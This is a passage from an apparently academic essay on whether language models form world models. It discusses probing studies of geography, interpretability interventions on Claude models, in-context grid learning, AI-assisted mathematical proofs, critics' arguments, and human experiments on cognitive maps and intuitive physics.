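$R^2$ is a poor measure of how well a probe locates places within a country, because most of the variation in latitude is between countries. For example, two towns in one country might be at latitudes 10 and 12, and two in another at 50 and 52. Their average is 31, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,604. A probe that gives each town its country's average, 11 or 51, is off by one degree every time, so its $R^2$ is $1 - 4/1604$, or 0.998. A probe that swaps the two towns within each country still scores 0.99.

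The real data show the same pattern. Predicting each place's position as the average for places in its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the networks. Predicting each figure's year of death from the true century gives an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding. Within countries, the predictions from the smallest Llama 2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes. Those from GloVe, one of the static embeddings, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no method came close to putting people in the right order.

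Barenholtz could have made more of one result that favours the networks. He removed from Llama 2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. This probe could no longer put places in the right part of the world. But within countries, its correlation with the true positions was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23. An ordinary probe is trained to reduce the total error, most of which comes from mistaking the country, so it picks up less of the local detail in the activations. When Barenholtz also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this local detail was missing from the word vectors.

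Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States support the same conclusion. Even the smallest Llama 2 reached an $R^2$ of 0.80 there, and knowing the country can't help when every place is in the same one. Knowing the state could help, though, and Barenholtz did not test the static embeddings on those places, so we can't tell from these two papers how close the embeddings would come to 0.80.

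### Vectors for identified places and people

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, such as the 31 Washington Counties in the United States. Barenholtz therefore tried a different set of static vectors, with one for each Wikipedia article. Training fits each article's vector to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles connected to it by links. Each vector is still a fixed list of numbers based on co-occurrence, but it represents one particular place or person.

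Such vectors exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the historical figures. The table compares the methods on the test items that have one.

| Source of the numbers | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
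| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By $R^2$, the article vectors match Pythia on places and come within 0.02 of Llama 2 on years of death. This result weakens the original argument most, because the article vectors involve no network that could build a map. However, the comparison favors the article vectors, because each one is already matched to the right place, while a language model has to identify the place from its name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the data.

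Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is about 1,200 kilometres and the article vectors' is twice that. Pythia must therefore make more very large errors, since squaring gives those the most weight. This would happen if Pythia usually places a town fairly well but sometimes takes it for another town of the same name, although the paper does not test this explanation. Llama 2's predictions are more accurate than those from either Pythia or the article vectors.

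Barenholtz also ran a harsher version of the earlier test with countries, leaving whole continents out of the probe's training. Every method did worse than predicting the average. Llama 2 had an $R^2$ of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median error in longitude for places in the Americas was about 150 degrees. It is hard to tell whether this is strong evidence against a map, because longitude is not a linear function of position on a sphere. Even a network that represented the earth as a globe could fail if the linear probe was trained without examples from the western side.

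The control does establish that decoding coordinates from activations is not enough to show that a network has built a map. Much of this geography would fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a learned world model, because it is already in the counts of which words occur together. Those counts contain a rough map because people write about neighbouring places in similar ways. Even a rough map counts as a map in the sense of structural correspondence. Similarly, most people would say that someone who has never been to Peru knows something about where Arequipa is if they know it is a Peruvian city, even if they have no idea which part of the country it is in.

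The control can't show whether a model uses the decoded information when it answers a question. Barenholtz says this and points to interventions as a source of better evidence. A list of word vectors has no behaviour to change, so a successful intervention on a language model can't be compared with one on the word vectors.

### Changing a concept partway through an answer

In an early experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark searched the smallest Llama 2 for individual units aligned with the direction their probes had found, and chose one that tracked release dates. They gave the model sentences saying that a famous song, film or book by a certain person "was written in 19" and had it complete the year. Holding the unit at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works.

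They also switched off units that tracked location. Switching off one made the model much worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about Mount Etna's rank among active volcanoes. Switching off another mostly harmed predictions about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. That second unit may respond to climate, which varies with latitude, more than to location itself. These are a few units in one small model, and the published examples are the ones with the largest effects.

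Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since run interventions on models that people actually used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin. The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" from similar sentences.

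Single units in a large model usually respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features that are mostly inactive and often stand for something a person can name. They labelled the features by looking at the texts that activated them, and traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Some features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because they had traced these steps in the substitute, this was only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features, which they had found with a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

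So the model was using a representation of Texas that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Researchers found the same mixture of representation and rules of thumb in Othello-GPT. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and that the published cases are successes. A single example proves that this kind of processing happens, but not how often.

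A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), gives some idea of how often. For each token in the vocabulary, its method finds the direction in activation space that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. Researchers can then measure how strongly the activations point along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swap the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. When they did this to a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its answer changed from 8 to 6.

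They repeated the exchange on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, given that only one answer counted as a success. However, the direction for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the exchange would change the answer without any reasoning in between. The researchers checked this by exchanging the answers directly. That worked only at later layers, which suggests that the model represents the spider first and works out the number of legs afterwards.

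In another experiment, researchers exchanged "France" for "China" in several sentences, using the same change each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A network that had memorised a separate link for each question would not be expected to respond this way. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for numbers.

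The study also found that a model can represent information without using it. Given a passage in Spanish, the model represented the word "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, replacing that representation with the one for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish despite the same replacement. It must have been getting the language from somewhere else for that task, which is the kind of duplication that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warned about.

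This matters for interpreting probes, because most of what one probe found had very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers built an ordinary probe for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions and split its direction into two parts. The first part, made of the word directions described above, accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the first part fixed.

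Together these experiments show that language models use representations of countries and states to work out answers, and that the same representation serves several questions. This answers the objection that a probe may find facts the model doesn't use. The experiments are weaker evidence for a map, because moving from Dallas to Texas to Austin only requires knowing which things belong to which, and a list of facts without distances would be enough. To show that a large model uses a map, researchers would have to shift a city's represented position, say 500 kilometres north, and see whether the model's answers about distances, directions and neighbouring towns all changed to fit. None of the interventions described here did that, though Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas came much closer with their edits to the taxi network.

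### Structures that appear only in the prompt

Paris and Texas appear many thousands of times in the training data. But a few sentences about which room leads to which can be enough for a novel's reader to picture a house that exists nowhere else. To represent such a house, a language model has to build the layout in its activations as it reads.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on spatial problems, including ones about relations between objects, orientation and coordinates. Linear probes could read the relevant quantities from the middle layers, but with an $R^2$ of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in those layers with ones from a different case moved the answers towards that case, so the models were using the information. But this information faded quickly, and the representations for different kinds of problem had little in common. The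 paper contrasts this with the maps in animals' brains, which support many kinds of spatial task at once.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran a purer test, in which the structure is entirely new. They built on an experiment by Core Francisco Park and colleagues, in which unrelated common words are randomly assigned to the squares of a grid. The model reads the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring squares, without being told that there is a grid. As the walk goes on, the activations for neighbouring words become more alike, until the distances between the words' activations roughly match their distances on the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this with four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one OLMo 2 model. They used grids of 16 and 25 words, and lines of the same lengths,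 for which the models read pairs of neighbours in random order.

They then tested whether the models could use the grid structure. When the walk was part of the model's own reply and it only had to continue the walk, the next word was usually a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word a few tokens later in its reply, it often failed. The activations during the walk matched the grid at least as well in the second case as in the first, so the two cases differed in how well the model used the structure.

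In a second task, the researchers followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked for the partner of a new word. No open model did well, and the best results were about 40 per cent, on the 16-word grid. For pairs one square apart, that is not much better than naming any word that had appeared next to the given one, which would be right a third of the time. That strategy does not work for pairs two squares apart, so the models must have been making some use of the grid there. When the researchers gave the coordinates of every word, some of the models scored above 75 per cent, so these models could work out the rule but could not reliably apply it to a grid they had to infer from the walk. The activations for the words also followed the grid less closely in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk.

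Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better. Lepori and colleagues tested two versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Some did reasonably well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the researchers did not check whether the models had put the words in the right squares. All four models date from 2025, and the results are little guide to what the far stronger models of late 2026 can do with the same prompts.

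Lepori and colleagues call the representations "inert" outside the walk, which seems right for the open models. But this doesn't show that the models have no world model of any kind. The taxi network learned the streets and how to use them from millions of routes, while these models had a single walk of at most a couple of thousand words through a place made of arbitrary nouns. Nobody gave people the same task, but a person with a pencil would probably draw the grid and read the answers off it. Someone who had to listen to the walk once and answer from memory might recall which words had been neighbours and still be unable to say what lay two squares below "city".

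## What the performance of deployed language models shows

We can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it used a grid, a list of neighbours or something else to produce them, but the answers can rule out some explanations. If the right answer was in the training text, the model may have copied it, so the most informative answers are correct ones that nobody had written down.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made an earlier version of this argument in *Does AI Understand the World?*. He grants that science has no agreed test for understanding, but he thinks some behaviour is very hard to explain without it. He gives the example of a model that is fine-tuned to follow instructions in English and can then follow them in other languages. This is fairly weak evidence, because the training text includes a lot of translated material, and a network could learn from it to treat equivalent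 sentences alike. New mathematical results are better evidence, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, and people can check whether the new proof is valid.

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

If you draw nine dots an inch apart in a row, eight pairs are exactly an inch apart. A three-by-three grid gives twelve such pairs, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of these pairs grows as dots are added. A carefully spaced grid of $n$ dots gave him about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that for every pattern the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 would also shrink towards zero. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had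 disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The model's patterns have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid has many pairs of points at distance 1 because some of its diagonal distances are exactly 1. Since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, the point $(3/5, 4/5)$ is exactly one unit from the origin. On a grid with a spacing of one fifth, each point far enough from the edge has twelve others at distance 1, four along the grid lines and eight on diagonals. Finer spacings allow more directions, but the grid then needs more points, and the gain gets smaller.

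The model replaced the whole numbers behind this grid with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Each forms a regular lattice in a space of $2f$ dimensions, and the proof flattens a piece of that lattice onto the plane. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In their version, the pattern has at most $A^f$ points, and each has on average at least $B^f$ others at distance 1, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed numbers above 1. A pattern of $N$ points therefore has at least

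$$\tfrac{1}{2} N^{\,1 + \log B/\log A}$$

pairs, and the extra term in the exponent no longer shrinks.

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, says that to find this, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős had repeatedly said was true, expect other number systems to help, and know enough advanced number theory to see that suitable ones exist. Sawin explains that few people would have expected other number systems to help because taking more and more points from any one larger system gives Erdős's old bound again. Someone who made this obvious first attempt would see no sign that changing systems is worthwhile.

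This is strong evidence that the model did more than recombine sentences. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a model that continued the existing literature in the most typical way would have tried to prove it. Yet according to Arul Shankar, another of the nine, the model spent a large majority of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. A proof also fails if any necessary step fails, so combining plausible sentences from number theory papers would almost never produce a valid one.

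The model recombined existing ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood writes in Alon and colleagues that the literature already contained closely related ideas, which the model's paper did not properly credit. She believes that a team with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had asked them to look. But much human mathematics also applies known tools to new problems, which requires working out what each tool implies in its new setting. The experts had also relied on what they heard from one another. Timothy Gowers admits that he never thought to try disproving the conjecture, because he was too convinced by a story that turned out to be wrong.

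OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Wood points out that one published success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those errors matter when deciding how far to trust such a model, but one valid proof still shows that a model can find one.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, an AI model found a result that anyone can check with school arithmetic. The 1939 Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone within any small enough region, and the conjecture was that it can then also be undone as a whole.

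The counterexample is a map of three-dimensional space. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the formula, which is slightly shorter with $w$ standing for $1 + xy$:

$$F(x,y,z) = \big(w^3 z + y^2 w(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xw^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big).$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so nobody given that result could tell which point it came from. For the second point, the last coordinate is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$.

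The formula is much harder to find than to check. The determinant of a map of this kind can have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

Mathematicians have since explained much of the cancellation. A cubic such as $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor, so multiplying the factors sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the two factors share no root, a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and it stays clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally. Tao shows that a suitable three-dimensional set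 of such pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and that multiplication on it gives essentially the formula above.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the formula. The model can't have copied the formula, because nobody had written it before. But the formula would look the same whether the model reached it through the geometry of factors or through a computer search, so we can't tell from it how the network represents polynomials.

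A blog post from the same week, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), describes a failure on the same subject. The blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and that the problem was still open. That had been true until a couple of days earlier, and a mathematician who had missed the news over the weekend would have said the same. A model's knowledge can be out of date even on a subject where it can do original work.

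### Learning from whether an answer works

After training these models on next-token prediction, developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable, even if no person ever wrote the steps in them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method, without human-written solutions, had raised a language model's score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

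Models can also check their ideas while they work. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After more encouragement from an employee, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks. It still did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the function, which subagents then proved again from scratch.

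In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson makes fun of the view that language models only stitch words together. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and even a proof that nobody yet understands is evidence about the system that helped produce it.

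The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a more relevant objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He calls the result amazing but stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and he concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can do by itself than the unit distance result, which the model produced in one attempt without human help. However, most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt each, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

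These results don't show how well the same models would handle a physical or social situation. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested. Both could be right. A simulator can test whether a robot's grip will hold, though only as accurately as it imitates real objects, whereas no program can test in advance whether a seating plan will offend a guest.

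### What the critics argue

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Someone who predicts that a cup will stay on a tilted tray sees the mistake when it slides off, whereas training on text only corrects a model's predictions to match the words the writer used. Karvonen's chess network supports Sutton's argument, since it apparently imitated weak players after random opening moves. Claude's reply about the Jacobian conjecture also repeated what people had been saying.

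Predicting text is the same as predicting events when the text records events accurately, as a list of Othello moves does. Reinforcement learning also answers much of Sutton's objection for mathematics and programming, because the model's attempts succeed or fail regardless of what people would have said. It doesn't answer the objection for cups and trays unless the training includes them. Sutton also complains that models stop learning once people start using them. That is still true of a model whose weights stay fixed, although it can use new information within a conversation.

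Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who favours training them largely on video, has argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2022 he said that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Chatbots soon answered questions about this correctly, so his prediction was wrong. Because people had written about his example by then, however, the correct answers are only weak evidence that chatbots understand physics.

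LeCun also argues that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument as a formula. If each token keeps the reasoning correct with probability $p$, then $n$ tokens do so with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.999$, the probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current models can evidently notice and correct at least some of their errors. The unit distance model reached a valid proof after hundreds of pages of reasoning, and Claude abandoned 650 failed ideas before it found one that worked.

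Alaswad and colleagues also ran an experiment with a game they invented, called FLUX. They described its rules in ordinary English and turned them into a simulator. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator won about 79 per cent of their games, while language models playing from text won about 11 per cent. The language models made invalid moves, lost track of the state of the game and planned only a short way ahead.

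The gap is large, but the two groups faced different tasks. The trained agents had practised the game and received its exact state, while the language models had to work out the state from text. A person who had just read the rules might also lose to someone who had practised for weeks with the board in view. A language model that writes programs could also, in principle, turn the rules into a simulator and consult it during play. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that new games are hard to track through text than that language models can't represent them.

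### Altered tasks and misleading failures

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that the way to expose a model's shortcut is to change a familiar task slightly. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles such as "If 'abcd' changes to 'abce', what should 'ijkl' change to?" The answer is "ijkm". Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet and set the same kind of puzzle. People still did well, but the models did much worse, which suggested that the models had relied more on the usual alphabet than on the idea of a next letter.

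Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the altered puzzles also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it could solve such puzzles. So the original failure was real, but it did not show that the model lacked the idea of a next letter. These models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Mitchell's method of altering a familiar task is still useful, since a model that has only memorised the usual version should fail the altered one.

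Marcus made a similar argument in 2025. Chatbots could recite the rules of chess but still made illegal moves, and he took this as a sign that they had no stable model of the board. That inference calls for caution, because Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks made illegal moves even when a probe could recover from the network a board position that ruled those moves out. The taxi network trained on random walks also took wrong turns despite its accurate map, while the networks trained on shortest routes did well with little sign of a usable map.

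To find out which of these a deployed model resembles, researchers would have to examine its activations and intervene on them while it worked on the task. Outsiders can't do this for the most impressive results. OpenAI has not released the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and according to Scientific American, even the mathematicians who verified the proof saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

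## Experiments on what people and networks learn from direct experience

Psychologists can't edit a person's thought and see what changes, so they have to infer what people know from what they do. Outsiders who study OpenAI's model have the same problem. Some of the psychologists' experiments closely resemble the tests on the taxi networks, and people fail many of them.

### A maze with impossible shortcuts

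Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, had people wear a headset and walk through a virtual hedge maze 11 metres across. Eight objects, such as a well and a cactus, stood in its corridors. For one group, the maze contained two "wormholes", which made it impossible to draw on a flat map without contradiction. Anyone who walked into a wormhole saw an unbroken corridor, but the program moved them 6 or 10 metres across the maze and rotated the maze around them by 90 degrees.

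People explored the maze for eight minutes, going through each wormhole between five and six times on average, and then practised walking from a home point to each object. They learned the maze about as easily as a second group learned an ordinary version. On routes where a wormhole would help, they used it 84 per cent of the time, and their average walk was about half as long as the other group's. None of the 20 people in the wormhole group mentioned anything odd about the maze, though one person in 11 did in a second experiment.

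Warren and colleagues then removed the hedges and asked people to walk straight from one object to where they remembered another. For objects near the wormholes, people were off by an average of 37 degrees, in the direction the wormhole route suggested, compared with 4 degrees in the ordinary maze. The remembered directions also contradicted one another. The direction from a well to a cactus should be the reverse of the direction from the cactus to the well, but in the wormhole maze such pairs were an average of 75 degrees away from being exact reverses, compared with 9 degrees in the ordinary maze.

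Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a labelled graph, a network of places joined by paths, with rough path lengths and junction angles but no overall coordinate system. But *Metric information in cognitive maps* found that a flat, distorted map, fitted as closely as possible to those lengths and angles, predicted the same shortcuts about equally well. In either case, people can navigate with a map that is badly wrong. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people in impossible mazes usually took the shortest route to objects they had seen, although an earlier study found gross pointing errors in such mazes.

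Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi network had no coherent map because the map implied by its routes was tangled. By that standard, the people in the wormhole maze had no coherent map either. But the maze itself was inconsistent, so their contradictory shortcuts are partly evidence that they had learned it well. The ordinary maze is a fairer comparison with Manhattan. People's average error in the ordinary maze was small, though each person's shortcuts to the same kind of target typically varied by nearly 30 degrees.

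### Distorted geography

People also make systematic errors about real places. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno from memory. Most drew a line to the north-east. Reno is actually north-west of San Diego, although it is in Nevada, which is mostly east of California. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the direction between two places only if both are in the same state or country, and otherwise work it out from the positions of the states or countries.

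*Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) reports that Stevens and Coupe found the same error when people learned made-up maps, so hearsay about states can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment it describes, students judged an ordinary campus building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. On any single map those two distances would be equal, and Tversky doubts that people have one coherent map of a place.

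Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked three language models 14 questions of this kind, ten times each. When the positions of the states or countries suggested the wrong answer, GPT-4 was right 33 per cent of the time and Llama 2 only 7 per cent, compared with 86 and 89 per cent on the other questions. The models tended to wrongly place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, as people had in the 1970s. GPT-4 sometimes printed the correct coordinates of both cities and still gave the wrong direction.

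These models are old, but newer ones still make the error. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) used an enlarged set of 22 questions and measured 70 per cent accuracy on the ones where larger units mislead. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent when the prompt included the coordinates. They also gave 14 models the coordinates of cities and asked them to name the cities. Depending on the model, 59 to 97 per cent of answers had the right country, but only 1 to 23 per cent had the right city.

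The models may have learned the error from people's writing, or they may make it for the same reason people do, because they have better information about the larger unit than about the place. Barenholtz's results fit the second explanation, since linear probes on Llama 2 identified a place's part of the world much better than its position within a country. Both explanations may be true, and these tests can't distinguish between them.

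### Moving objects and everyday devices

Everyone has years of experience with moving objects, but many people describe their motion incorrectly. *Naive physics*, a 1980 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports a study in which Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed 47 students diagrams of balls travelling along curves, either in a tube or on a string. The students, 32 of whom had taken a physics course, had to draw each ball's path after it left the tube or the string let go. The correct path is always a straight line, but 33 per cent drew a curve for a C-shaped tube, 51 per cent for a spiral tube and 30 per cent for the string. Some said that the tube gives the ball a curving momentum that gradually wears off, which resembles a medieval theory of motion.

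The same people may do better when they see the motion. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) found that adults were better at picking out the natural path for the curved-tube problem from moving displays than from still pictures. More experience doesn't reliably remove the error. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) found that preschoolers drew the path as well as college students did, while school-aged children made more mistakes than either group.

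These results resemble those for the network trained on planetary orbits, which predicted positions almost perfectly but gave absurd answers about forces. A person who can catch a ball may draw its path wrongly. Good performance therefore doesn't show that someone knows the underlying rule, and a test of explicit rules can miss knowledge that people use in practice.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, as many found they couldn't say how the parts worked together. Ratings fell much less for facts such as capital cities, and hardly at all for procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit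 and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that being able to see a device's parts makes people think they could explain it from memory.

Someone who can't explain how a toilet works still knows that pressing the handle empties the bowl. This is a model of what an action does, and it covers only the part of the mechanism the user needs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect to find similarly local models in general-purpose networks.

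### Physical judgement as simulation

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people judge physical scenes by running a rough simulation, much as a video game calculates where objects will go. Their program looks at a tower of blocks, but knows the blocks' positions only approximately. It draws $k$ slightly different guesses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ about the arrangement, runs each through a physics simulator, and averages the results:

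$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} F(s_i),$$

where $F(s_i)$ is the share of the blocks that fall in run $i$. A tower that is balanced but precarious stands in reality and falls in many of the runs, because small errors in the positions are enough to topple it. People make the same mistake about such towers. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's judgements, while a simulation with the exact positions reached only 0.64.

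On this view, people have a world model in the stronger sense. But Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found a pattern that simulation shouldn't produce. They showed participants the start of a physical event and asked how likely it was that one thing would happen, or that this and a second thing would both happen. Participants consistently rated the two together as more likely than the one alone. Participants couldn't have reached these ratings by counting outcomes over several complete simulations, because every simulation that contains both events also contains the first.

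Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in 2021 that people may simulate only the objects they are attending to. Mentioning a second event changes the simulation by drawing attention to objects they would otherwise leave out. This explanation would preserve the theory but make it harder to refute. Like Othello-GPT, people seem to combine a model with shortcuts.

### Infants who test surprising objects

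People rarely write down what happens when someone drops a toy car, because everyone knows, but an infant can find out by dropping one. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall, or a toy car that seemed to roll off a shelf and stay in the air. Other infants saw the same objects behave normally. The infants who had seen an impossible event were better at learning a new fact about the object, such as the sound it made, and preferred playing with it over a new toy.

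Infants who had seen the ball go through the wall also tended to bang it on the table, and those who had seen the car float tended to drop it. In a later study, Jasmin Perez and Feigenson found that infants lost this special interest once they saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall.

Banging and dropping are interventions in Kori and Russo's sense. The infant decides when the object falls, so a hidden reason for someone else's action can't distort the result. The infant also chooses the most helpful action, testing solidity when solidity is in doubt. A language model in training gets whatever text comes next and can't select the observation that would correct its prediction.

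### Discovering causes

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are good at passing on what people already know, while children are also good at finding out what is true. Their main evidence on causal learning comes from experiments with a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it. One blicket is enough in some versions, while others need two together. Children of about four can work out which rule applies by trying objects, but language models given written descriptions of such trials mostly failed.

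In another of their tasks, people and models had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People often mention rulers and compasses together, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, adults about 95 per cent and GPT-4 about 76 per cent. The other models did worse.

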